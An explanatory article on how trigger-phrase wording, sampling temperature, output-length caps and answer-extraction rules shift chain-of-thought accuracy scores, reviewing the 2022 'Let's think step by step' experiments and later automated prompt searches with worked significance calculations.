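# How Trigger Wording, Temperature and Output Length Change Chain-of-Thought Scores

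## How wording, temperature and length enter an accuracy score

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Researchers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually score it by accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. On tests of reasoning, models often score much higher when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In 2022, researchers found that a short instruction such as "Let's think step by step", known as a trigger phrase, can be enough to produce a chain of thought.

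An accuracy score from such a test describes a model under particular conditions, several of which the tester chooses. The tester picks the wording of the trigger phrase and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The tester also sets the output cap, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may generate in one response. Sometimes the score depends heavily on these settings, even though none of them is part of the arithmetic or logic in the question. A robustness check repeats a measurement with these settings changed to see whether the conclusion still holds. It is harder to determine what passing or failing the check means about a model's ability, and it helps to know first where each setting acts.

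### One question from prompt to mark

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows how text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered at the time, answered one question when prompted with many different trigger phrases. The question comes from MultiArith, a set of 600 school word problems that need more than one operation. The problem is to find how long Megan's Halloween candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbors and 5 from her older sister and eats 8 a day.

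In the plain condition, the prompt was the question followed by "The answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continued with "3 days", which is wrong.

The chain-of-thought condition took two calls to the model. The first prompt contained the question and "Let's think step by step." The model added 11 and 5 to get 16, then split the 16 pieces into two days of 8. In the second call, the researchers sent back the question, the trigger phrase and all of this reasoning, followed by the answer-extraction phrase "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continued with "2". A small program then took the first number in that continuation, compared it with the answer key and marked it correct.

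The trigger phrase is part of the input, so it takes effect before the model generates anything. Temperature affects every token the model picks. The output cap cuts off any response that reaches it, finished or not, and has no effect on shorter ones. Kojima and colleagues varied only the phrase. They always took the most probable token and capped responses at 128 tokens.

The marking step is also somewhat suspect, because it checks only one number. When the trigger phrase was a remark about a good restaurant nearby, the model wrote that the candy would last 2.2 days. The extraction step turned this into "2", and the program marked it right. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much the extraction rule can matter by marking one set of responses in three ways. The responses came from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answering GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 grade-school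 test questions. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for wordings like "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate sums. So a new trigger phrase could in principle change a score just by changing how the model lays out its answer, even if the arithmetic is no better or worse.

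### Temperature and the choice of each token

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step it takes in everything so far, both the prompt and its own output, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters in that conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "2" with a score of 2 and "3" with a score of 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Halving the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, and doubling it to 2 changes them to 0.62 and 0.38. A higher temperature therefore makes the model choose "3" more often, although "2" always remains more likely.

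As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula divides by T, so T cannot actually be zero, and software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that this does not guarantee the most probable response overall, because a very likely continuation can follow a less likely first word that greedy decoding would not choose.

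Many testers also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. Its effect depends on the temperature. With p = 0.7 and T = 1, the token "2" reaches the threshold alone at 0.73, so "3" can never appear. At T = 2, the probability of "2" falls to 0.62, so both tokens stay in. This assumes that the software applies the temperature before top-p, as it usually does. A paper that reports the temperature without the top-p value therefore describes only part of the randomness in sampling.

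At temperatures above 0, the same prompt can produce different responses. Fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, makes a run repeatable in principle. Testers who use these temperatures usually report pass@1, the share of questions that a single response gets right, often averaged over several runs.

Temperature can change a model's expected accuracy as well as the noise around it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with an example of true/false questions that the model answers in one token. The model's probability of picking the correct token varies evenly across the questions, from one third to 1. At temperature 1, the expected accuracy is the average of these probabilities, 67%. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely token, so the model correctly answers every question where that probability is above one half and misses those where it is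 below. Three quarters of the range lies above one half, so accuracy rises to 75%. If most of the probabilities had been below one half, greedy decoding could have lowered the score instead.

A chain of thought samples many more tokens than a one-word answer, and each token can introduce an error. If every token in a 100-token solution had a 1% chance of causing a fatal error, only about 37% of solutions would avoid one. At 0.1% per token, about 90% would. These figures are only illustrative, because real models sometimes correct themselves and many tokens don't affect the answer. Still, a temperature that doesn't hurt accuracy on one-word answers may hurt it on long ones.

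Greedy decoding does not remove all variation, although Kojima and colleagues described their greedy results as deterministic. Computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) write in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that these errors accumulate, and that the same model can give different responses depending on the hardware, the software and even which other requests it processes in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it can then differ. Verma changed only the software component that computes the model's attention and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts, though different text can still receive the same mark.

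### Why written steps help, and why they need room

An ordinary model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. In the plain condition, it had to add Megan's candy and divide the total before writing its first digit. In the chain-of-thought condition, it could write "16" first and then only had to divide, because each generated token becomes input for the ones after it.

If chain-of-thought helps by storing intermediate results, it should help most on problems that need several steps. The results in Kojima and colleagues fit this account. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, but accuracy on AddSub, a set of easier problems that do not need several steps, fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. I would not call this proof, because AddSub also started much higher and had less room to improve.

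The trigger phrase affects how much the model writes, and so whether it reaches the output cap. Given "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", the model restated Megan's question as three numbered steps, explained what a sum is, reached 16, and stopped mid-sentence before dividing. The response was almost certainly truncated, meaning cut off at the cap, which was 128 tokens. The answer-extraction phrase still produced the correct answer, "2 days". Given "Let's think about this logically", the model finished the whole calculation in three short lines. A phrase that encourages thorough reasoning can therefore score lower because its responses are longer, even when all phrases are tested under the same cap.

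How large this effect can get is clear from a sweep in which Verma changed only the cap, with Qwen3-8B answering GSM8K under greedy decoding:

| Output cap (tokens) | Responses truncated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The row for 256 is more misleading than the first row. Readers are unlikely to conclude from the first row that the model cannot do school arithmetic, but 52% is a believable score, and only the truncation rate shows that cut-off answers lowered it.

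Past a certain point, raising the output cap has little effect, because the cap affects only responses that would otherwise have run past it. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens in a companion run, 7 of the 1,319 final answers changed, and the average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens.

The 2022 experiments used the same cap as the 128-token row but reached 78.7% on MultiArith. The comparison is loose because the questions and the model differ, but the pipelines also differ. Kojima and colleagues made a second call that forced the model to give an answer from its reasoning, even if that reasoning was unfinished. Verma applied extraction rules directly to the cut-off text, where a response with no final answer usually fails.

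### Models trained to reason

Text-davinci-002 was an ordinary instruction-following model. It wrote a chain of thought when the prompt encouraged one and otherwise tended to answer immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering even when the prompt doesn't request one. Trigger wording, temperature and output length all work differently on these models.

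If anything, the cap matters more. According to OpenAI's developer guide, reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The user does not see these tokens, but they count toward the cap, so a response can end as "incomplete" with no visible text. The guide recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, nearly 200 times the cap of the 2022 experiments. Verma tested Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with its reasoning mode off and on. Accuracy was 51.55% with the mode off, as shown in the table, and 8.4% with it on. With reasoning on, every response hit the cap and the average answer was zero tokens long, so the correct answers presumably came from numbers that the extraction rule happened to find in the unfinished reasoning.

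A trigger phrase is less useful with a reasoning model, because the model will reason anyway. OpenAI advises giving it a goal, constraints and an output format without prescribing every step. Wording may not even be able to switch the reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a line asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons, and it has replaced trigger phrases on many reasoning models.

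Testers often cannot set the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit it for this model. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". The newer GPT-6.2 Astra rejects that effort level. Outside testers therefore cannot run an ordinary temperature sweep on some of the strongest models and must use open-weight ones such as Qwen3-8B, where every setting is available.

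### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that a new phrase raises a score by three points. Whether this means anything depends first of all on how many questions the test has. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool. With one response per question, marked right or wrong, it is

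$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. These are the tests that come up most often in experiments on prompts and sampling, with the standard error for a model that gets 80% right:

| Test | Questions | Content | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
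| MultiArith | 600 | School word problems with several operations | 1.6 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | 1.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | A sample of competition problems from the larger MATH set | 1.8 points |
| AIME | 30 per year | A US competition for strong high-school students, two papers of 15 | 7.3 points |

A model that solves 24 of one year's 30 AIME problems scores 80%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 94%. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the three-point improvement would be less than one extra problem solved.

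Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get a steadier score. If a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true/false questions, a greedy run has exactly the same standard error as a run with one sampled response per question. The greedy run removes the randomness in the responses but adds an equal amount of variation between questions, which averaging repeated responses cannot reduce. Sampling four responses to each question and averaging them halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Even unlimited sampling could not cut the variance by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

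Comparing two phrases is easier than the table suggests if both are tested on the same questions. Most questions are either easy or hopeless under both phrases, so they carry no information about the difference. The usual paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the questions whose result changed. These are the b questions answered correctly under only the first phrase and the c questions answered correctly under only the second. If the phrases are equally good, each of these b + c changes is like a fair coin toss.

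*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 items, comparing a plain prompt with a repair method. The arithmetic would be the same for two trigger phrases. Both conditions succeed on 7 items and both fail on 4, so those 11 drop out. Of the other 9, the new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. A fair coin gives a split at least this lopsided in 20 of 512 cases, or 3.9%, which is just under the customary 5% threshold. For larger tests there is a shortcut, the version with a continuity correction in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026):

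$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5% level. The example comes to 36/9 = 4.0.

The same difference in accuracy can pass or fail this test. Suppose one phrase scores 78% on MultiArith and another 75%, a gap of 18 questions. If 30 questions are answered correctly only with the first phrase and 12 only with the second, the statistic is 6.9, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If the counts are 100 and 82, the gap is still 18 but the statistic is 1.6, and chance could easily explain it. Distinguishing these cases requires the question-by-question results, which a table of accuracies doesn't include. Ignoring the pairing also usually overstates the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and one question in ten changes its result, treating the two scores as independent overstates it by a factor of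 about 2.2.

Some questions change their result even between two runs of an unchanged model, so testers should judge whether two phrases differ by the imbalance between b and c, not by the total number of changes. A balanced result doesn't prove that the phrases work equally well, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that they do, a tester needs an equivalence test, with the largest tolerable difference set in advance.

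## Sixteen trigger phrases on one arithmetic test, 2022

The first chain-of-thought experiments gave a model several problems with worked solutions before the real question. Kojima and colleagues replaced these examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", which raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight solved examples instead, accuracy was 33.8% when the examples gave only the answers and 93.0% when they included the working. The phrase therefore gave most of the benefit of worked examples without anyone having to write them.

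The benefit depended on the model. PaLM, a Google model much larger than most of the others tested, rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on the same problems. Two smaller OpenAI models, text-ada-001 and text-curie-001, stayed below 5% with or without the phrase. The comparison of different phrases covered only text-davinci-002 on MultiArith.

### What each phrase scored

Kojima and colleagues sorted their sixteen phrases into three groups. Instructive phrases encourage reasoning, misleading phrases discourage it or point it in the wrong direction, and irrelevant phrases have nothing to do with it. The last column gives the number the marking program extracted for the problem about Megan's Halloween candy, where the right answer is 2. In two cases this number came from a wrong figure in the model's text, shown in brackets.

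| Phrase | Group | Accuracy | Days of candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7% | 2 |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3% | 2 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5% | 2 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Instructive | 72.2% | 2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Instructive | 70.8% | 2 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3% | 2 |
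| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5% | 16 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Instructive | 55.7% | 2 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7% | 2 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8% | 8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7% | 4 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7% | 11 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3% | 8 |
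| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5% | 2 (from 2.2) |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5% | 2 (from 2.75) |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1% | 8 |
| (no phrase) | | 17.7% | 3 |

The weakest instructive phrase scored 45.7%, while the highest score for any phrase in the other groups was 18.8%, about the same as with no phrase. Scores for the instructive phrases also varied by 33 points, so the way a phrase encourages reasoning matters too.

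Part of the reason may be that the prompt placed the phrase after a letter marking the start of the answer, so the model continued from it as if the answer had already begun. "First," contains no instruction, but a solution that opens with this word usually goes on to a first step, and it scored nearly as well as the best phrase. "Let's think" is an unfinished sentence. On the candy problem, the model completed it with "about this in terms of days" and then answered 16 days, apparently adding the candy without dividing it. "Abrakadabra!" doesn't suggest any particular continuation, and the model went straight to an answer.

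The three groups come from an earlier experiment that found almost the opposite. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. With a few labeled examples to learn from, the models did just as well with an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes in the prompt as with a proper instruction. The examples may have taught the task regardless of the prompt, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller version of a model called T0 did equally well with instructive and misleading prompts even without examples. The models also only chose between answers such as "yes" and "no", so a prompt could not help by getting them to write out intermediate steps, which is how the phrases in the 2022 experiment seem to have worked.

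### How much of the ranking is noise

For the winning phrase, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{600}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 75% to 82%. The model answered 472 problems correctly with "Let's think step by step" and 464 with "First,". The top two phrases are therefore only 8 problems apart.

A table of accuracies doesn't show which problems changed result between the two phrases. But with a gap of 8 problems, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 only if at most 12 changed. That would be surprisingly few for two phrases that lead to different written solutions, so the order of the top two is probably not established.

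The winning phrase beat "Let's think" by 127 problems, or 21 points, and the totals alone show that this gap is statistically significant. For a given gap, McNemar's statistic is lowest when the two phrases differ on as many problems as possible. The winning phrase failed on 128 problems, so "Let's think" can have solved at most 128 that the winner missed, in which case it missed 255 that the winner solved. The statistic would then be 126²/383, or about 41. It is more realistic to assume that the two phrases failed on some of the same problems, which would make the statistic higher.

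For phrases in between, a rule of thumb comes from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. By that rule, gaps above about 3.3 points would count as significant here, so "Let's think about this logically", 4.2 points behind the winner, would just qualify as worse. I would still leave the order of the top three open, because the rule comes from pairs of models rather than phrases, and because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. An automated search soon beat "Let's think step by step" with a phrase that scored 82.0% with the same model, according to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022).

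All of these figures depend on the 600 problems being independent, which is doubtful. In one problem, Luke earns 9 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and spends 3 dollars a week. Like Megan's problem, it requires adding two numbers and dividing the sum by a third number, so a phrase that fails on one may well fail on the other. For related questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much scores within each group move together. On three real tests, it was between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the simple standard error. Even if the standard error tripled, the 21-point gap would still be too large to attribute to noise, but the differences among the top six phrases would be much harder to interpret.

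### Did greedy decoding remove the randomness?

Kojima and colleagues gave no error bars. In the checklist at the end of their paper, they explain that they mainly used greedy decoding and that "there are no randomness for the experiments". That claim is too strong, even if it refers only to repeated runs.

Hardware and batching can change a greedy response, and the researchers could control neither because they used OpenAI's hosted service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) suggests that running a model on more processors may add to the variation. The evidence closest to the 2022 setup is a single user's report on OpenAI's developer forum, *Observing discrepancy in completions with temperature = 0*. The user sent identical requests to text-davinci-003, the next model in the series, and got responses that usually differed slightly but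 could differ hugely for complicated prompts.

Better evidence comes from other models. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. An earlier version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), found that the extracted answers were far more stable than the full text. That is reassuring for the phrase comparison, which scored only the extracted number.

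According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, only a few close calls still vary between runs at temperature 0. Suppose the model got 30 of the 600 MultiArith problems right in only half of all runs. Its total would typically vary by √(30 × 0.25), or 2.7 problems, which is about half a percentage point. The number 30 is invented, but the estimate suggests that noise between runs could matter when comparing the top two phrases and would hardly affect the comparison with "Let's think".

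Error bars would be needed even if the runs were perfectly repeatable. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true/false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Another equally good set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each total would typically vary by about 5 from one set to the next. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the tester only cares about these questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. But the interesting claim about "Let's think step by step" is that it helps with multi-step arithmetic in general, and the uncertainty of 1.7 points applies in full to that claim.

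### The wording of the baseline

Kojima and colleagues also ran their main comparison with two different answer-extraction phrases, and this check has received less attention than the list of triggers. The default phrase named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is". The alternative was simply "The answer is". With a chain of thought, both began with "Therefore". The table shows four of the twelve tests:

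| Test | Extraction phrase | No trigger | "Let's think step by step" | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Names the format | 17.7% | 78.7% | 61.0 |
| MultiArith | Plain | 22.7% | 79.3% | 56.6 |
| StrategyQA | Names the format | 12.7% | 54.8% | 42.1 |
| StrategyQA | Plain | 54.3% | 52.3% | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | Names the format | 12.8% | 91.4% | 78.6 |
| Coin Flip | Plain | 53.8% | 87.8% | 34.0 |
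| Date Understanding | Names the format | 49.3% | 67.5% | 18.2 |
| Date Understanding | Plain | 33.6% | 61.8% | 28.2 |

StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no questions, such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, and each requires several facts to answer. In the 500 Coin Flip questions, a coin starts heads up, four people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to determine whether it is still heads up.

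Guessing would get about half of the answers right on both tests, so scores below 13% can't simply reflect weak reasoning. To choose the wrong option 87% of the time, a model would usually have to be able to tell which one was right. More likely, the model often continued "The answer (Yes or No) is" with something other than "yes" or "no". The marking program looked for the first "yes" or "no", so a response with neither would be marked wrong. With the plain phrase, the scores rose to 54.3% and 53.8%, only slightly better than guessing.

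On StrategyQA, the whole 42-point gain disappears with the plain phrase. On Coin Flip, the gain falls from 78.6 points to 34.0, and 41 of the 44.6 points lost come from the higher baseline. The remaining gain equals 170 of the 500 questions, so written steps probably did help the model keep track of the coin. The paper reports both sets of results and says that the trigger phrase brought no gains on commonsense questions, the category that includes StrategyQA, though someone who saw only the default scores could easily have concluded otherwise.

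The scores without a trigger phrase are probably more sensitive to the extraction phrase because it is the only text between the question and the answer. After a chain of thought, the text usually already contains an answer for the model to repeat. The plain phrase does not always improve the baseline. On Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test, it lowered the score without a trigger by almost 16 points, perhaps because it left out the instruction to pick a letter.

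The main MultiArith result holds up well under this check, since the gain is 61.0 points with one phrase and 56.6 with the other. But the baseline alone changed by 5 points, or 30 problems, more than the gap between the first and third trigger phrases.

### The cap, the dates and obedient wrong answers

The 128-token cap probably led to some wrong answers even with the highest-scoring phrase. In one MultiArith problem, a box holds 9 chocolate bars at 3 dollars each, and Wendy sells all but 3 of them. After "Let's think step by step", the model introduced a variable x and reached the cap while still setting up the algebra. The extraction call then produced 12 dollars instead of the correct 18.

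Kojima and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers given after this trigger phrase and put 20% of them in a residual category that includes truncation. If the same share held for all 128 wrong answers, the category would contain about 26 problems, or 4 points, and truncation can explain only some of them. There is no such count for the other phrases. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", whose solution to the candy problem was cut off, scored 6.5 points below the best phrase, and a higher cap on output length might have narrowed that gap.

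The test dates are another weakness. The researchers ran the nine instructive phrases and the baseline in April and May 2022, but all seven misleading and irrelevant phrases in August. If the service changed between those dates, the change would appear in the table as a difference between groups. They do not report repeating "Let's think step by step" in August, which would have been a simple check. I doubt the dates explain much. The August scores lie between 9.3% and 18.8%, close to or below the spring baseline of 17.7%. To explain these scores, a change in the service would have had to remove most of the benefit of a chain of thought while leaving direct answers about as good as before.

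The misleading phrases are harder to interpret, because a low score can mean that the model did what it was told. When told to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer, the model worked out that Megan's candy would last 3 days, wrote that this was incorrect, and gave 4 days as the correct answer. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would score zero, and one that ignored the second half would probably score near 78.7%. The model actually scored 18.7%, almost the same as the baseline, but it may have made many of its errors deliberately, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish those from failed arithmetic.

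Two other phrases in this group raise the same problem. After "Don't think. Just feel.", the model gave an answer with no working. After the phrase about counting the letter "a", it reported 11 (there are nine) and answered "11 days". Webson and Pavlick had treated good performance under misleading prompts as a sign that models did not understand instructions as people do. By that standard, some of the low scores here suggest that the model did understand its instructions, and a model that still scored 78.7% when told to reach an incorrect answer would be better at arithmetic but worse at following instructions.

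## Trigger phrases found by search, and whether they transfer

People wrote all sixteen phrases in the 2022 comparison. Researchers soon built search programs that can try hundreds. A language model proposes phrases, and the program scores each one on sample questions, then keeps the best or asks for new ones that resemble them. The phrases found this way usually score higher than "Let's think step by step" on the test they were chosen for. It is less clear how much of the gain is luck, and whether a phrase keeps its advantage with a different model or test.

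### Three search methods

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* describes Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), the method behind the 82.0% on MultiArith. A model is given a few questions with their answers and generates instructions that could have produced those answers. APE collects 50 candidates by default, scores them on a small batch of questions, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on further batches. It can also have the model reword the best candidates, but this brought only marginal improvements.

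To find a trigger phrase, the researchers changed the scoring rule. They collected questions that text-davinci-002 had answered correctly after "Let's think step by step", along with its reasoning, then searched for the phrase starting with "Let's" that made this reasoning most probable. The winner was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". It raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K and by 3.3 points on MultiArith, and it beat the old phrase on 6 of the 12 tests that Kojima and colleagues had used. The scoring rule favors phrases that reproduce the old phrase's successes, so it isn't obvious why the winner should solve problems that the old phrase got wrong.

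Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the proposing model more information. Their method, OPRO, works in rounds:

1. A prompt lists the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, from worst to best, shows three sample problems, and asks for a new phrase that scores higher.
2. The proposing model writes eight new phrases at temperature 1.0.
3. A second model answers the same sample of about 260 GSM8K training questions with each new phrase, using greedy decoding.
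4. The new phrases and their scores join the list, and the next round begins. A full run has 200 rounds.

When the proposing model's temperature was 0 or 0.5, the search often stayed on one phrase for tens of rounds. At 1.5 or 2.0, the model more often ignored the list.

One run used PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training, to answer the questions. It started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." scored 80.2% in round 107. That last phrase also scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." The search used earlier scores as feedback. When the model wrote 50 phrases at once without that feedback, none beat the starting phrase.

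*Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSTINCT, a search method meant to need fewer trials. Each phrase starts as a long list of numbers, which the open-weight model Vicuna-13B turns into a sentence. A small neural network learns to predict the sentence's score from Vicuna's internal state. The search then picks the list with the highest predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries lists whose predicted scores could be wrong. It tries 40 lists at random and 125 chosen this way. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, answers the questions.

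| Test | Questions | "Let's think step by step." | Phrase found by INSTINCT | Accuracy | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 71.8% | "Let's think about it." | 74.5% | 36 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 254 | 52.4% | "I have a new solution." | 54.7% | 6 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 400 | 76.3% | "Let's use our brains." | 81.0% | 19 |

None of these phrases mentions steps. A chat model probably writes out its working on such questions anyway, so a trigger phrase would have less effect than it did in 2022.

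### What a gain of 20 questions is worth

APE's phrase solved 492 of the 600 MultiArith problems and "Let's think step by step" solved 472. Whether those 20 extra problems are evidence of a better phrase depends on how many answers changed in each direction. These are four of the possibilities, with McNemar's statistic for each:

| Newly right | Newly wrong | McNemar's statistic | Significant at 5%? |
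|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 18.1 | Yes |
| 40 | 20 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 70 | 50 | 3.0 | No |
| 128 | 108 | 1.5 | No |

The last row is the extreme case, because the old phrase failed on only 128 problems and the new one on 108. The difference is no longer significant if about 94 answers, or 16% of the test, change between the two phrases. Two different phrases could easily change that many, so the gain may be noise.

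The AQUA-RAT result is much weaker. With a gap of six questions, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only if "I have a new solution." corrected six wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. If it corrected seven and spoiled one, the statistic would be below 3.84. With a result this weak, it would be unwise to try to explain why the phrase helps with algebra.

### The best of many looks too good

Searching over many phrases also tends to overstate the winner's score, and a paired test on the final two phrases does not correct this. Suppose 16 phrases each have a true accuracy of 75% on problems like those in MultiArith. On 600 problems, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true accuracy. The winner would score about 78% in the search but would average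 75% on new problems.

In practice all the phrases face the same questions. If the test happens to contain easy ones, every phrase benefits, and this shared luck doesn't help any of them win. Writing ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two phrases, the expected overestimate is

$$\text{bias} \approx 1.77 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of a single score, which corresponds to a correlation of one half. At that correlation, the bias is 1.25 standard errors, or about 2.2 points in this example.

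The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The multiplier is about 2.2 for 50 phrases and 3.4 for 1,600, the number that OPRO proposes in a full run. These figures assume equally good phrases with independent errors, but a real search produces many near-copies, so the actual bias should be smaller. Using fewer questions also increases the bias. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks with at most 250 examples each, OPRO scored its phrases on a fifth of the examples, or at most 50 questions, which gives a standard error of around 6 points. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher on the questions used for the search than on the test questions, which is about what selection from so small a sample would produce.

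The remedy is to score the winner on questions that played no part in choosing it. The three methods differ in how well they do this:

- **INSTINCT** has the cleanest design. Lin and colleagues chose each phrase on 200 training questions and reported its accuracy on separate test questions, so selection did not inflate the gains above. Ordinary sampling noise remains.
- **OPRO** also searched on training questions. However, the published table gives the phrase with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the test questions did help to pick among the finalists.
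- **APE** used reasoning that came from the data of Kojima and colleagues, on the same suite of tests that later supplied the reported accuracies. The description of this experiment mentions no held-out questions.

The flaw in OPRO's reporting matters little for its main result. "Take a deep breath" beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points, or 111 questions. With a standard error of 1.1 points, even picking the best of 1,600 phrases on the test set would add less than 4 points. McNemar's statistic is also at least 19, however the two phrases' correct answers overlap. But there is no evidence that mentioning breathing caused the gain. "Break this down.", which another run found, scored 79.9%, only four fewer correct answers than "Take a deep breath".

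APE's result is harder to judge. The overlap in questions could have helped its phrase, but the search maximized the probability of existing reasoning rather than accuracy, so the formula for the best of 16 does not apply directly. The baseline phrase also ranked first in the 2022 comparison, and luck may have inflated its score. That would make APE's gain look too small.

Testing on new questions does not protect against a faulty marking rule. On one of APE's other tasks, the model had to produce a word that rhymes with a given word. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%, but the search ranked an instruction to capitalize the first letter higher. That instruction scored 100% because the model returned the same word and the marking program counted every word as rhyming with itself. When the researchers added examples of real rhymes to the prompt, its score fell to 3%.

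### Near-synonyms and other models

The scores of similar phrases with PaLM 2-L should worry anyone who tests a model with only one. On the GSM8K test questions, Yang and colleagues measured:

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |

The last phrase combines the meanings of the other two but scores worse than both. It scores 22 points below the first, a difference of about 295 questions, which is too large to be explained by sampling noise or selection.

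The phrase's position may be part of the reason. As in the 2022 comparison, the model continued from the phrase as the start of its answer, and "Let's work together" could open a lesson or a conversation as easily as a solution. This is a guess. The accuracies alone can't rule out that some responses hit the output cap or gave the answer in a form the marking program missed.

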